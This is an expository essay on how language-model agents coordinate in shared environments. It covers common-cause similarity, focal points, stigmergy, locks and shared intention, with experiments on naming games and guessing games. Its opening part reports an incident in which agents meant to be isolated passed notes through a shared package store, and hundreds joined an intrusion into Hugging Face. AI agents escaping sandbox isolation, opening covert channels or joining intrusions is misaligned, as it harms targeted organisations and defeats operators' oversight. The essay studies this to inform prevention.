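# Coordination among language-model agents in a shared sandbox: what observed cooperation shows and does not show

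## Groups of language-model agents and the claims their cooperation invites

Language-model agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to what other agents do or say. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems.

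How to prevent a repeat depends on whether those agents were merely alike, were reacting to one another or were pursuing something together. Closing a message channel stops agents from influencing one another through it, but does not change behaviour that each copy of a model would have shown alone.

### Agents, runs and records

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly so that the model can use tools and act on the results. The program sends the model a text containing the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. Agents usually also have what Transluce, a lab that builds software for studying AI systems, calls persistent state, such as files that remain from one turn to the next.

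A run is one agent's work on one task, from launch until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. In training and testing, a program called the scorer then decides whether the agent has passed.

During a run, the agent usually works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. In OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, each run's sandbox was an isolated container with a command line, a Python interpreter, a browser and a way to install software packages. Network rules were separate from the container and varied with the task. This confinement is a matter of degree, because an agent that can install packages has a connection to whatever service supplies them.

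The transcript of a run records the agent's actions, their results and, if the operator kept it, the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The chain of thought is often the best available clue to why an agent did something, but it is model output, not a recording of the computation that produced the action. Transcripts are also long. Transluce mentions hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) for a single transcript, and many of those that Wijk and colleagues examined had millions.

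Developers have several reasons to launch many copies of one model at once. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model attempts a large number of tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Testing also requires many attempts, because a single try can't show that a model solves a task one time in five. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports most of its results as average pass rates over many attempts, which generate thousands of transcripts. In ordinary work, running several agents in parallel can make searching or writing code faster.

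Copies of one model share the same weights, which are the numbers set by training. They differ only in the text each has received so far and in the randomness in how each picks its next word.

### How agents come to share an environment

Operators often set up teams on purpose. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a user designing a tool to track to-do comments in code asks for three teammates, one for user experience, one for technical architecture and one to play devil's advocate. The main agent launches them and fills a shared task list, and the teammates can message each other directly. A neat division of roles in such a team may reflect little more than the prompt that asked for it. Claude Code also offers subagents, which only report back to the agent that launched them. OpenAI has comparable features and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging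 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), switches them on for a fraction of its training and test runs so that agents can delegate work.

Other agents share only files. Two coding agents working in the same folder may have no way to send messages, yet each can open a file that the other has changed. Coordination through traces in a shared environment, without direct messages, is called stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. Operators often try to prevent it because agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. For parallel sessions that touch the same files, Anthropic recommends worktrees, which are separate working copies of a code repository. Its agent teams lack that separation, so Anthropic advises dividing the work so that each teammate owns a different set of files.

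Operators are most likely to miss the arrangement in which separate sandboxes share a service. OpenAI's containers were separate, but many of them got software from one package store that the company hosted internally. In May 2026, during a training run, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, other agents were finding notes like this by the next day. Nobody had designed the store as a communication channel, but it worked as one because many agents could both write to it and read from it.

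An operator who believes the sandboxes are isolated will attribute any similarity between agents to the model or the task, which is a mistake if the agents share a store like this. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute the similarity to influence between agents, when a shared store only makes that influence possible.

### Five claims about a group of agents

Someone who looks at the work of several agents may want to say any of the following about them.

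1. The agents acted alike. Their actions or results match more often than they would if each agent's behaviour were independent of the others'. A comparison of outputs can establish this.
2. The agents influenced one another. At least one agent did something that it would not have done if another agent had acted differently. Support for this requires a channel, the right order in time and some evidence of what the agent does when the other is absent.
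3. The agents divided the work. Each took its part because of what the others had taken or offered to take. If an operator split the job in advance, the work was in separate parts from the start, but the agents did not divide it.
4. Some agents bore a cost for others. An agent gave up something that mattered for its own task, such as budget or its chance of passing, in order that others might gain. Wijk and colleagues use the term "self-risking experiments" for tests in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the group.
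5. The agents held a shared intention. There was a joint plan that each party held, knew the others to hold, and would adjust its own part to fulfil. Philosophers disagree about what exactly such a plan requires, but the readiness to adjust is what makes it more than a set of matching private plans.

The claims are ordered by how much they attribute to the agents, but a claim that attributes more does not always depend on those that attribute less. An agent can give up resources to help another without any division of work, for instance by using half its budget to answer a stranger's question.

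Agents can influence one another without coordinating. In early July 2026, the volume of agent activity brought down OpenAI's package store, and an outage like that can disrupt the work of an agent that has never detected another. Coordination requires an agent to adjust its behaviour to what others do or say, and cooperation also requires it to do something that helps others reach their goals.

To claim that an agent made a sacrifice, an observer has to know what the agent stood to lose. Wijk and colleagues found that in the July incident, agents recruiting others for risky tests looked for peers with little budget left. If such a peer already had almost no chance of passing, it gave up much less than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

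The weaker claims are hard to tell apart even in a very small case. Take two coding agents, copies of one model, in a repository where two tests fail. When they finish, one agent has changed the file that reads dates, the other has changed the file that prints invoices, and both tests pass. At least three histories could lie behind this result:

- The operator gave each agent a different test to repair. Each went to the file that its test pointed to and fixed it by the same method. They acted alike, with no contact at all, and they ended up in different files because they had different instructions.
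- Both agents had the full list and both would have begun with the dates. One was slower. When it opened the date file it found the repair already there, so it moved on to the invoices. The slower agent reacted to the faster one, which never learned that it had company.
- One agent wrote in a shared task list that it would take the dates, and the other replied that it would take the invoices.

Agents can produce the same repository, line for line, whether they merely behave alike, influence runs only one way between them, or they really divide the work. The finished repository alone therefore can't be used to tell which of these happened.

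Rerunning the task with one agent absent would help show whether the other was responding to its work. An agent that moved to the invoices only because it found the dates repaired will start on the dates when it works alone, while an agent whose instructions named the invoice test will go to the invoices either way. But the rerun cannot show whether one agent simply reacted to the other's work or the two had agreed on a plan. To determine that, an observer needs the agents' messages or a record of which agent read what and when.

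### Common cause

When the operator hands out the two tests and the agents never meet, their similarity has a common cause. A shared source, such as the same model or task, makes them behave alike without either influencing the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise in a 1956 book. Suppose two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). According to his principle, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), either A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier factor C causes both.

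Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia entry's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%, even though neither has infected the other.

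Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't help us predict whether the other is. Reichenbach says that the bad food (C) "screens off" one actor's illness (A) from the other's (B), meaning that p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C), and the same holds when C is absent.

Screening off suggests a way to look for contact between agents. Two isolated copies of a model given the same prompt sample their outputs independently, so with the model and prompt held fixed, one copy's behavior should not help predict the other's. If it does, something else connects them, which could be a communication channel or another shared circumstance, such as a service that fails for both at once.

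The principle concerns patterns over many cases and does not establish the cause in any single case. On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 0.88, so there is still a fair chance that they fell ill separately. Similarly, an investigator cannot determine why two particular agents did the same thing on a particular occasion just from the tendency of copies to act alike.

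*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how strong the common cause is for language models. The study collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

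These figures probably overstate what the models themselves contribute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs already passed the 0.8 mark. Much of the similarity thus comes from answering the same question. Some remains, since the pairs in the original study passed the mark two to three times as often, but neither group collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample still has a striking case of likeness without contact: of 750 answers from 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% used a river. (Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.)

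*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports an experiment with better controls. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on hints, and gave each player one of two hidden conventions for interpreting them. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention, four separate times per model. When a player had received a hint, and so had given the models some evidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. But when one of its four answers about such a player was wrong, the other three were also wrong 78% of the time, compared with 41% for OpenAI's weaker GPT-5.4-mini. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% for three independent readers of the same accuracy.

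Most of this came from the games rather than the model, because some players were hard for any reader to interpret. After Beaumaster and Schrater adjusted for difficulty and each model's accuracy, GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess of joint errors, but copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected. Teams of different models did not show that excess, though they still made joint errors due to difficulty. The task and the model are therefore separate causes of joint errors, and in this experiment the model's share was larger for the more accurate models.

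People are also wrong together on hard questions, so the contrast with human teams is one of degree. In data from a forecasting tournament, Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. Pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the shared predictions might not explain the difference. A training course is a far weaker bond than identical weights, but human colleagues rarely have anything that close in common. When two of them make the same odd mistake, it is reasonable to suspect that they have talked. The same coincidence between two copies of one model is much weaker evidence of contact, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the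 agents in the July 2026 incident were copies of a single model.

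## Theory: how copies of one model can coordinate, and what shared intention adds

Similarity between copies of one model makes contact between them hard to detect, but it can also help them coordinate. Their actions may fit together because they settle on the same convention, react to traces of one another's work, claim tasks or follow a coordinator's assignments. None of these mechanisms requires a shared intention, so identifying one of them doesn't establish whether the agents also had a joint plan.

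### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often match their choices without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. Players who choose at random succeed 1% of the time. People do better because many name 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such options focal points. The payoffs do not favour them, but they stand out, and each player can expect the other to notice this.

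Aharon and colleagues put 28 questions from earlier experiments with people to more than 20 language models. The instruction was either to pick any answer, to guess what another player would pick, or to coordinate with that player. To measure agreement, they used the probability that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose answer j. If eight of ten players choose one answer and two choose another, the index is (56 + 2)/90, or about 0.64.

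In the main comparison, seven models agreed more often than people did when told only to pick. Their advantage narrowed when the instruction was to guess or coordinate, and people then did clearly better on half of the questions. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. One OpenAI model's longer deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options.

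The result for "pick" matters most here because players given that instruction have no reason to match. Schelling's players choose an option because they expect others to choose it, but copies of a model may choose the same option just because the model tends to. The group still gets any benefit of matching.

One such benefit is that agents can find each other's work. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save values under names. In each group, two agents each needed a number that only the other could compute. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Even so, agents often read values that others had saved. In the original version of the experiment, 396 of 615 such reads used names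 that appeared in the tasks, such as "C_A". Nobody had told the agents to name their results this way, but the same name appeared in both agents' task text.

The same habit can do damage. In a second version with different wording, copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano never looked at the list of saved names. They used generic names such as "calc" and "temp", and so overwrote each other's values. In 61 of the 76 cases where one copy read another's entry, it had returned to a name it had used itself and found a different value there.

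Similarity is also a handicap when agents should do different things. Copies with identical prompts need something to tell them apart, such as an identification number. If every agent knows its number and sees the same list of tasks, they can divide the list without exchanging messages by each taking the task with its own number. Copies of one model are more likely to choose the same rule than agents running different models, but they may still differ. For example, some might count the tasks from zero and others from one.

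### Traces in a shared environment

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in the 1950s to explain how termites build a nest without anyone directing them. When one termite drops a pellet of soil, the pellet prompts the next termite to add to it. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises a later, more general account by Francis Heylighen, in which stigmergy has four parts: an agent that acts, a medium that preserves traces, the trace itself, and a "stimulation rule" that links the trace to later actions. The trace can be the work itself, such as a repaired file, or a marker, such as a note that the file needs repair.

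Guy Theraulaz and Eric Bonabeau, who study social insects, distinguish two kinds of stigmergy. In quantitative stigmergy, a stronger trace makes the same response more likely, as when ants follow a scent trail and strengthen it. In qualitative stigmergy, different traces prompt different actions. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of how agents coordinated through a wiki in one episode, classifies that coordination as qualitative because the agents used distinct labels that called for different follow-up actions.

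In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, one group consisted of copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two of its agents had to report the product of two numbers, C_A and C_B, but each could compute only one of them.

1. Both agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
2. One saved 34 under the name C_B, and the other saved 39 under the name C_A.
3. Both listed the store again, saw a name that matched the number they lacked, and read the value.
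4. Each multiplied the two numbers and submitted 1326, the correct answer.

The agents exchanged no messages, and the entries did not show who had written them. The two coordinated, but neither needed to know that the other existed. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent saved a value for another's benefit.

This sort of coordination can depend on a few words in a prompt. The agents' instructions asked them to check the workspace again before submitting. When the experimenters removed that request, GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries in 1 of 50 groups instead of 50 of 50. They also saved fewer results. They still looked at the store once, but it was empty then, and they did not look again after their partner had written to it.

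### Claims, locks and coordinators

Traces of finished work appear too late to stop two agents from doing the same job at the same time. To prevent this, an agent has to announce what it is about to do. It writes its name beside a free task on a shared list before starting work, and agents that read the list afterwards skip that task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies shared task queues like this as a form of stigmergy.

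The weak point is the moment between reading and writing. Two agents can both see that a task is free before either has claimed it. Something similar happened in the GPT-6 Astra group. Its other two agents, whose tasks needed no outside help, both found the store empty and then saved their results under the name "eighth_term", five seconds apart. The second result replaced the first. (When the agent that had saved 52 read the entry and got 77, it noted that the value was wrong and submitted 52 anyway.)

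A lock closes this gap by combining the check and the claim in one operation. The agent tries to create a file with a certain name, and the file system creates it only if no such file exists. If two agents try at once, one succeeds and the other gets an error. Some teams of coding agents use lock files this way. A lock file stops only the agents that check for it, and an agent that uses up its budget while holding a lock leaves the task blocked. Designers can make locks expire, but if they expire too soon, a second agent starts on a task that the first is still doing.

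A coordinator avoids competing claims altogether. One agent, or an ordinary program, keeps the list, sends each worker a task, collects the results and reassigns whatever a worker failed to finish. Fifty workers can cover 50 tasks without overlap even if each deals only with the coordinator and doesn't know the others exist. But the group then depends on the coordinator. If it splits the job badly, every worker gets a bad part, and if it is slow, they all wait. A group that nobody has organised must also choose its coordinator, and identical copies may all volunteer or all hold back. A focal rule such as "the agent with the lowest number decides" would settle this if the agents have numbers.

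### What division and communication save

Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising approaches, only one of which works, and each of 50 agents can try one approach per round. If each agent is assigned a different approach, the group covers 50 in the first round. If the agents choose independently and at random, some pick the same approach. Each agent misses a given approach with probability 0.99, and all 50 miss it with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the group covers an average of about 39.5 approaches (100 × (1 − 0.99^50)).

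Copies of one model probably won't spread out that evenly. If 25 of them pick the same option and the other 25 choose at random among the remaining 99, the group covers 1 + 99 × (1 − (98/99)^25), or about 23 options. If 40 pick the same option, the group covers about 11. That much crowding is plausible, since four in five of the answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected used the same metaphor for time.

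The comparison changes when the search continues for several rounds. With assignment, some agent reaches the working approach after 1.5 rounds on average. If each agent instead goes through the whole list in its own random order, the probability that nobody has found it after t rounds is (1 − t/100)^50. Adding this up for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an average of 2.5 rounds. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) finds that, for equally likely hiding places, searching without coordination takes essentially twice as long. The difference is smaller here because the search ends so quickly. A single agent would need 50.5 rounds on average, and so would fifty copies that all followed the same order, so most of the speed comes from having many agents that search in different orders.

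A lack of coordination slows a search more when some approaches are known to be better than others, because every agent then has reason to start with the best ones. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) proves that, on a list ordered by importance, k searchers who do not coordinate can be at most (k/4)(1 + 1/k)² times as fast as one. Fifty searchers would therefore be at most about 13 times as fast, compared with 50 times if they divided the list equally.

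In the example so far, only one agent has to succeed. If each of the 50 agents has its own copy of the problem to solve, sharing a discovery saves much more time than dividing the list. An agent that hears nothing from the others needs 50.5 rounds on average. If the agents search in random order and the first to succeed tells everyone, the discovery comes after 2.5 rounds on average and the others can use it in the next round. The announcement saves a typical agent about 47 rounds, and dividing the list as well would save one more.

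This calculation assumes that announcements are true and that reading them uses no resources. A false announcement can lead all 50 agents to pursue the same wrong approach. The amount of reading also grows quickly with the size of the group. If every agent posts one message per round and reads everyone else's, 50 agents read a total of 50 × 49 = 2,450 messages per round, and 100 agents read 9,900. In a group of 1,200, about as many as took part in the July 2026 exchange, each agent would have to read about 240,000 tokens per round even if messages averaged only 200 tokens. Agents can reduce this reading by posting only results, or by reading an index and opening only the entries that look useful, but then they may miss useful information.

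### What a shared intention requires

All of these agents could behave as described without any of them having a plan about the group. The philosopher John Searle argued that the same behaviour can be collective in one case and not in another. In his example, quoted in Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007), people scattered about a park each run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. A ballet company performing in the park could make the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together.

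Searle's better-known example concerns business-school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory that people help humanity most by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate sets out to help humanity in this way and believes that the others will do the same. Tieffenbach (2013) explains in *Invisible-hand explanations* that the graduates have the same ultimate goal and are aware of one another's intentions, but each pursues the goal individually. If they had made a pact on graduation day to serve humanity through selfish careers, Searle would say that they were acting collectively, even if each made exactly the same deals as they would have without the pact.

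Searle concluded that "we intend" is a basic attitude, which cannot be built out of "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. But it is still an attitude of one individual, who can be mistaken about whether there is a "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of someone who believes he is helping a driver push a stalled car, when the supposed driver is only stretching his calves before a run. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes "we" in its transcript provides evidence about itself at most, because whether a group shares the intention also depends on the other members.

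Michael Bratman, another philosopher, thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough if they connect in the right way. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes these connections for two people who intend to travel to Boston together:

- Each intends that the two of them make the trip, which is more than intending to get there himself.
- Each intends that the trip come about partly through the other's intention. This interlocking of intentions rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of the car.
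- Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that each respond to what the other does in ways that serve the trip.
- Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only if the other does.
- All this is largely out in the open, so that each is in a position to know it about the other. Bratman's earlier versions required common knowledge, in which each knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

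The two coding agents that agreed by message to repair the date file and the invoice file have compatible, openly shared plans. Yet each may be pursuing only its own goal of passing the tests with as little wasted effort as possible. To tell whether they meet Bratman's conditions, an observer would have to know what they do when something goes wrong. For example, the observer could check whether the agent repairing the dates warns its partner after changing a format that the invoice file relies on, or whether one agent helps when the other gets stuck or simply finishes its own part. In Bratman's example, a traveller who knows that his companion needs help with the luggage has a reason to help, because he intends for his companion to make the trip too.

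Agents can adjust to one another without sharing an intention. Bratman takes from Margaret Gilbert the example of strangers on a crowded sidewalk, who respond to one another to avoid colliding but are not going for a walk together. Agents that use locks to avoid overwriting each other's files may be no closer to a shared intention than those pedestrians. Two people can, however, share an intention to go to Boston for different reasons, so evidence that an agent passed on information only to solve its own task would not rule out a shared intention.

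These ideas can be applied to language models without first settling whether the models have intentions, because Bratman identifies intentions largely by what they do. An agent with a plan rules out options that conflict with it, considers how to carry it out, and keeps it unless there is reason to reconsider. An observer can check whether a plan in an agent's transcript has these effects on the agent's later actions. A positive result wouldn't be proof for someone who thinks intention also requires consciousness, but it would still help predict what the agents will do.

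### Children, chimpanzees and the division of roles

Bratman's conditions are often criticized as too demanding. *Let's pretend! Children and joint action* (Tollefsen, 2005) argues that standard accounts of joint intention presuppose a robust theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and intend. Young children lack this ability but still act jointly with others, so Tollefsen proposed revising Bratman's analysis to fit them. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* discusses a similar case, in which a child travels with a parent who has arranged to meet someone at a station. The child may have no plan beyond following the parent, but still seems to take part in what they are doing.

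Bratman has two replies. First, people may consciously intend only "that we do this", while the more complex contents remain implicit in how they are disposed to react. For instance, they may get annoyed with themselves when they fail to support the other's part. Second, he claims that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, not that they are necessary, so other psychological mechanisms could play the same role.

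These replies answer the objection, but they make the theory less useful for ruling shared intention out. Agents that meet Bratman's conditions have a shared intention on his account, but agents that don't might still have another kind. Language models also present the opposite problem from young children. A model can easily write that each agent knows what the other intends, but it is uncertain whether it would act accordingly if its partner ran into trouble.

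Researchers who study chimpanzees have long had to judge from behaviour alone whether the animals share a plan. Some chimpanzee populations hunt monkeys in groups, which *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes as almost certainly the most complex coordination of action among non-human primates. The primatologist Christophe Boesch observed such hunts in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire. He reported that one hunter drives the monkeys forward, others block their escape routes or chase them, and another waits in ambush ahead. Boesch regards this division of roles as collaboration in which the hunters anticipate one another's movements and work towards a common catch.

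The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains the same hunts without assuming a joint plan. Once one chimpanzee has begun the chase, the best way for a second to catch the monkey is to go where the monkey is likely to flee. A third then takes the best remaining position. Each animal is trying to make the catch itself, and the roles emerge because each responds to where the others already are.

*Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* reports that lone hunters at Taï had very little success, that success rose with the number of hunters, and that taking part in the hunt was the strongest predictor of getting a share of the meat. The sharing result agrees with an earlier finding by Boesch, also described in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*. These results fit Boesch's view but do not refute Tomasello's, because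 a chimpanzee that can expect meat for taking part has a selfish reason to join in.

Tomasello's case draws on wider comparisons between apes and children. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that his group tested great apes and two-and-a-half-year-olds and found that they reasoned similarly about space, objects and causes but differed greatly in social cognition and cooperation. Apes can tell what others are attending to, but children also attend to things jointly, with each aware that the other is doing so. If apes cannot do this, they would have trouble meeting Bratman's requirement that intentions be out in the open. However, by Bratman's own account, failing that requirement would not show that the hunters lack a shared intention, and tests of general ability do not show what happened in a particular hunt.

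The roles cannot settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the hunters end up in different positions. More informative evidence would be a chimpanzee staying at a post where it had little chance of making the catch or getting meat, or trying to bring back a partner that had dropped out. Like the chimpanzees in Tomasello's account, the coding agent that found the date file repaired took the best job left, so its choice of file doesn't settle the question either.

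## Controlled experiments: telling interaction from coincidence

Experimenters can start a group of language-model agents from the same conditions hundreds of times, control what each agent sees, and change one agent's memory while leaving everything else alone. This comes close to repeating the same hunt with and without a partner, which primatologists cannot do with chimpanzees. It lets experimenters check whether agents respond to one another or only act alike.

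### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how copies of a model come to share an arbitrary convention. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five plays, its partners' choices and its score. It did not mention a population, so no agent could aim for agreement across the group.

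The experimenters ran this game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each population consisted of copies of one model. With all four models, the population settled on one letter. Three of the models did so by about the 15th round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

A common cause could produce such agreement, and in one version of the game it probably explains most of it. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly preferred before they had any memory. With a ten-letter list that left out A, different populations of the same model settled on different letters, although some letters won more often than others. The model and the instructions were the same each time, so they cannot explain why the populations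 differed, which depended on the letters the agents had happened to play with each other.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured the effect of a single partner's choice. They had Llama 3.1 choose between two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time. If its memory showed that it had played Q while its partner played M, it chose M 95.1% of the time. If both had played Q, it chose M 0.3% of the time. Only the partner's letter differs between the last two cases, so this is direct evidence that one agent's choice influences another's.

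These reactions were not symmetrical. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences accumulate, and populations settled on M more often than on Q even though single agents showed no clear preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which an evaluator would miss by testing agents one at a time without any history.

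Once a population had agreed on a letter, the experimenters planted agents that always played the rival one. The share of planted agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The 2% came from Llama 3 in populations of 48, where it amounts to one agent, but the other agents remembered only three plays. Some populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents. Comparable experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%.

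Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also argued that consensus is almost automatic if agents keep whatever name last produced a match. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers they criticised accepted that leakage may spoil some experiments but denied that it rules out studying emergent behaviour in groups of models.

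Both objections mainly concern how spontaneous the process was. The prompt still listed every letter after a win, so no rule forced an agent to repeat the winning one, but in the two-letter game agents did so 99.4% of the time. A model might well have learned that habit from descriptions of the naming game. But an agent that recognises the game still doesn't know which letter to play, and unless all the agents already favour the same letter, they need to use one another's choices to settle on one.

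The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents influenced one another, and it shows coordination within pairs. It does not support the claim that the population shared an intention, because no agent had been told that a population existed. Agents on long tool-using runs also need arbitrary conventions, such as file names, and may spread them by repeating whatever worked last time. But they usually have other reasons to prefer one name and rarely get an immediate score for matching another agent's choice. The thresholds for overturning a convention also varied too much between models to predict what would happen in such runs.

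### Taking different parts

Copies of a model can match each other more easily than they can act differently. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a guessing game in which agents usually fail if they all make the same guess. In the main experiment, ten agents each named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents did not see one another's guesses or know how many others there were.

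Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 253, and each guesses the middle of the range that remains. They will soon get stuck, because ten guesses of 25 total 250 and ten of 26 total 260. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, for example with seven agents guessing 25 and three guessing 26. Riedl found that simple programs that guess the middle of the remaining range generally solve the game only when the target is divisible by the number of players.

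Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving rule.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who is fond of classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt included the personas and asked agents, as a secondary approach, to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guess to complement the group.

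#### Synergy and redundancy

All the agents receive the same feedback, so their guesses will tend to rise and fall together even if no agent is thinking about the others. Riedl looked for something beyond this by asking how well the agents' current guesses predict what comes next. The basic quantity is mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For two agents i and j, it breaks down as follows:

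I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two agents' guesses in one round, and T is the pair of guesses they make in the next. Uᵢ is the information about T that only agent i's guess provides, and Uⱼ is the same for agent j. R is redundancy, the information that either guess would provide alone. S is synergy, the information that only the two guesses together provide.

Two coin tosses illustrate the difference between synergy and redundancy. If the coins are fair and independent, and T records whether they match, seeing one coin gives you no information about T, but seeing both is enough to determine it, so the whole bit is synergy. If the coins are instead linked so that they always land the same way, and T records whether they show heads, seeing either coin is enough, so the whole bit is redundancy.

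Riedl expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, then sorted these distances into two bins because the games were too short to support more. A group's score was the median synergy across all its pairs of agents.

Another measure concerns the whole group. If V is the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, then:

S_macro = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when their individual contributions are added up. The measure can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it. Riedl also calculated how well any three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, which shows whether their behaviour is connected to the goal.

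#### Shuffled data

Small samples can produce apparent synergy by luck, and a shared trend can produce it without any adjustment between agents. To rule out both explanations, Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. The data can be laid out as a table with one row for each round and one column for each agent. A row shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a score that falls after this shuffle depended on which agent made which guess. A column shuffle moves short blocks of rounds to other points in the game, which keeps brief sequences intact but breaks any longer process in which agents adjust to one another.

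Riedl also corrected the data before some of these comparisons, either by removing each agent's trend over time or by subtracting what the simple halving programs would have done. Those programs respond to the feedback but can't coordinate, so whatever remains is more likely to reflect coordination.

With GPT-4.1, the group measure exceeded its shuffled baseline under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a significance test that 5% should pass by chance, so the result depends on pooling 600 groups. On the pair measure, 37% of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

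The choice of correction could reverse the result for pairs. When Riedl used three bins and removed time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. When he instead subtracted the halving programs' behaviour, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 2.5% of the time). Riedl considers this the stricter test because it removes behaviour that needs no coordination. That reason is sensible, but the finding is not yet secure because it depends so much on the correction.

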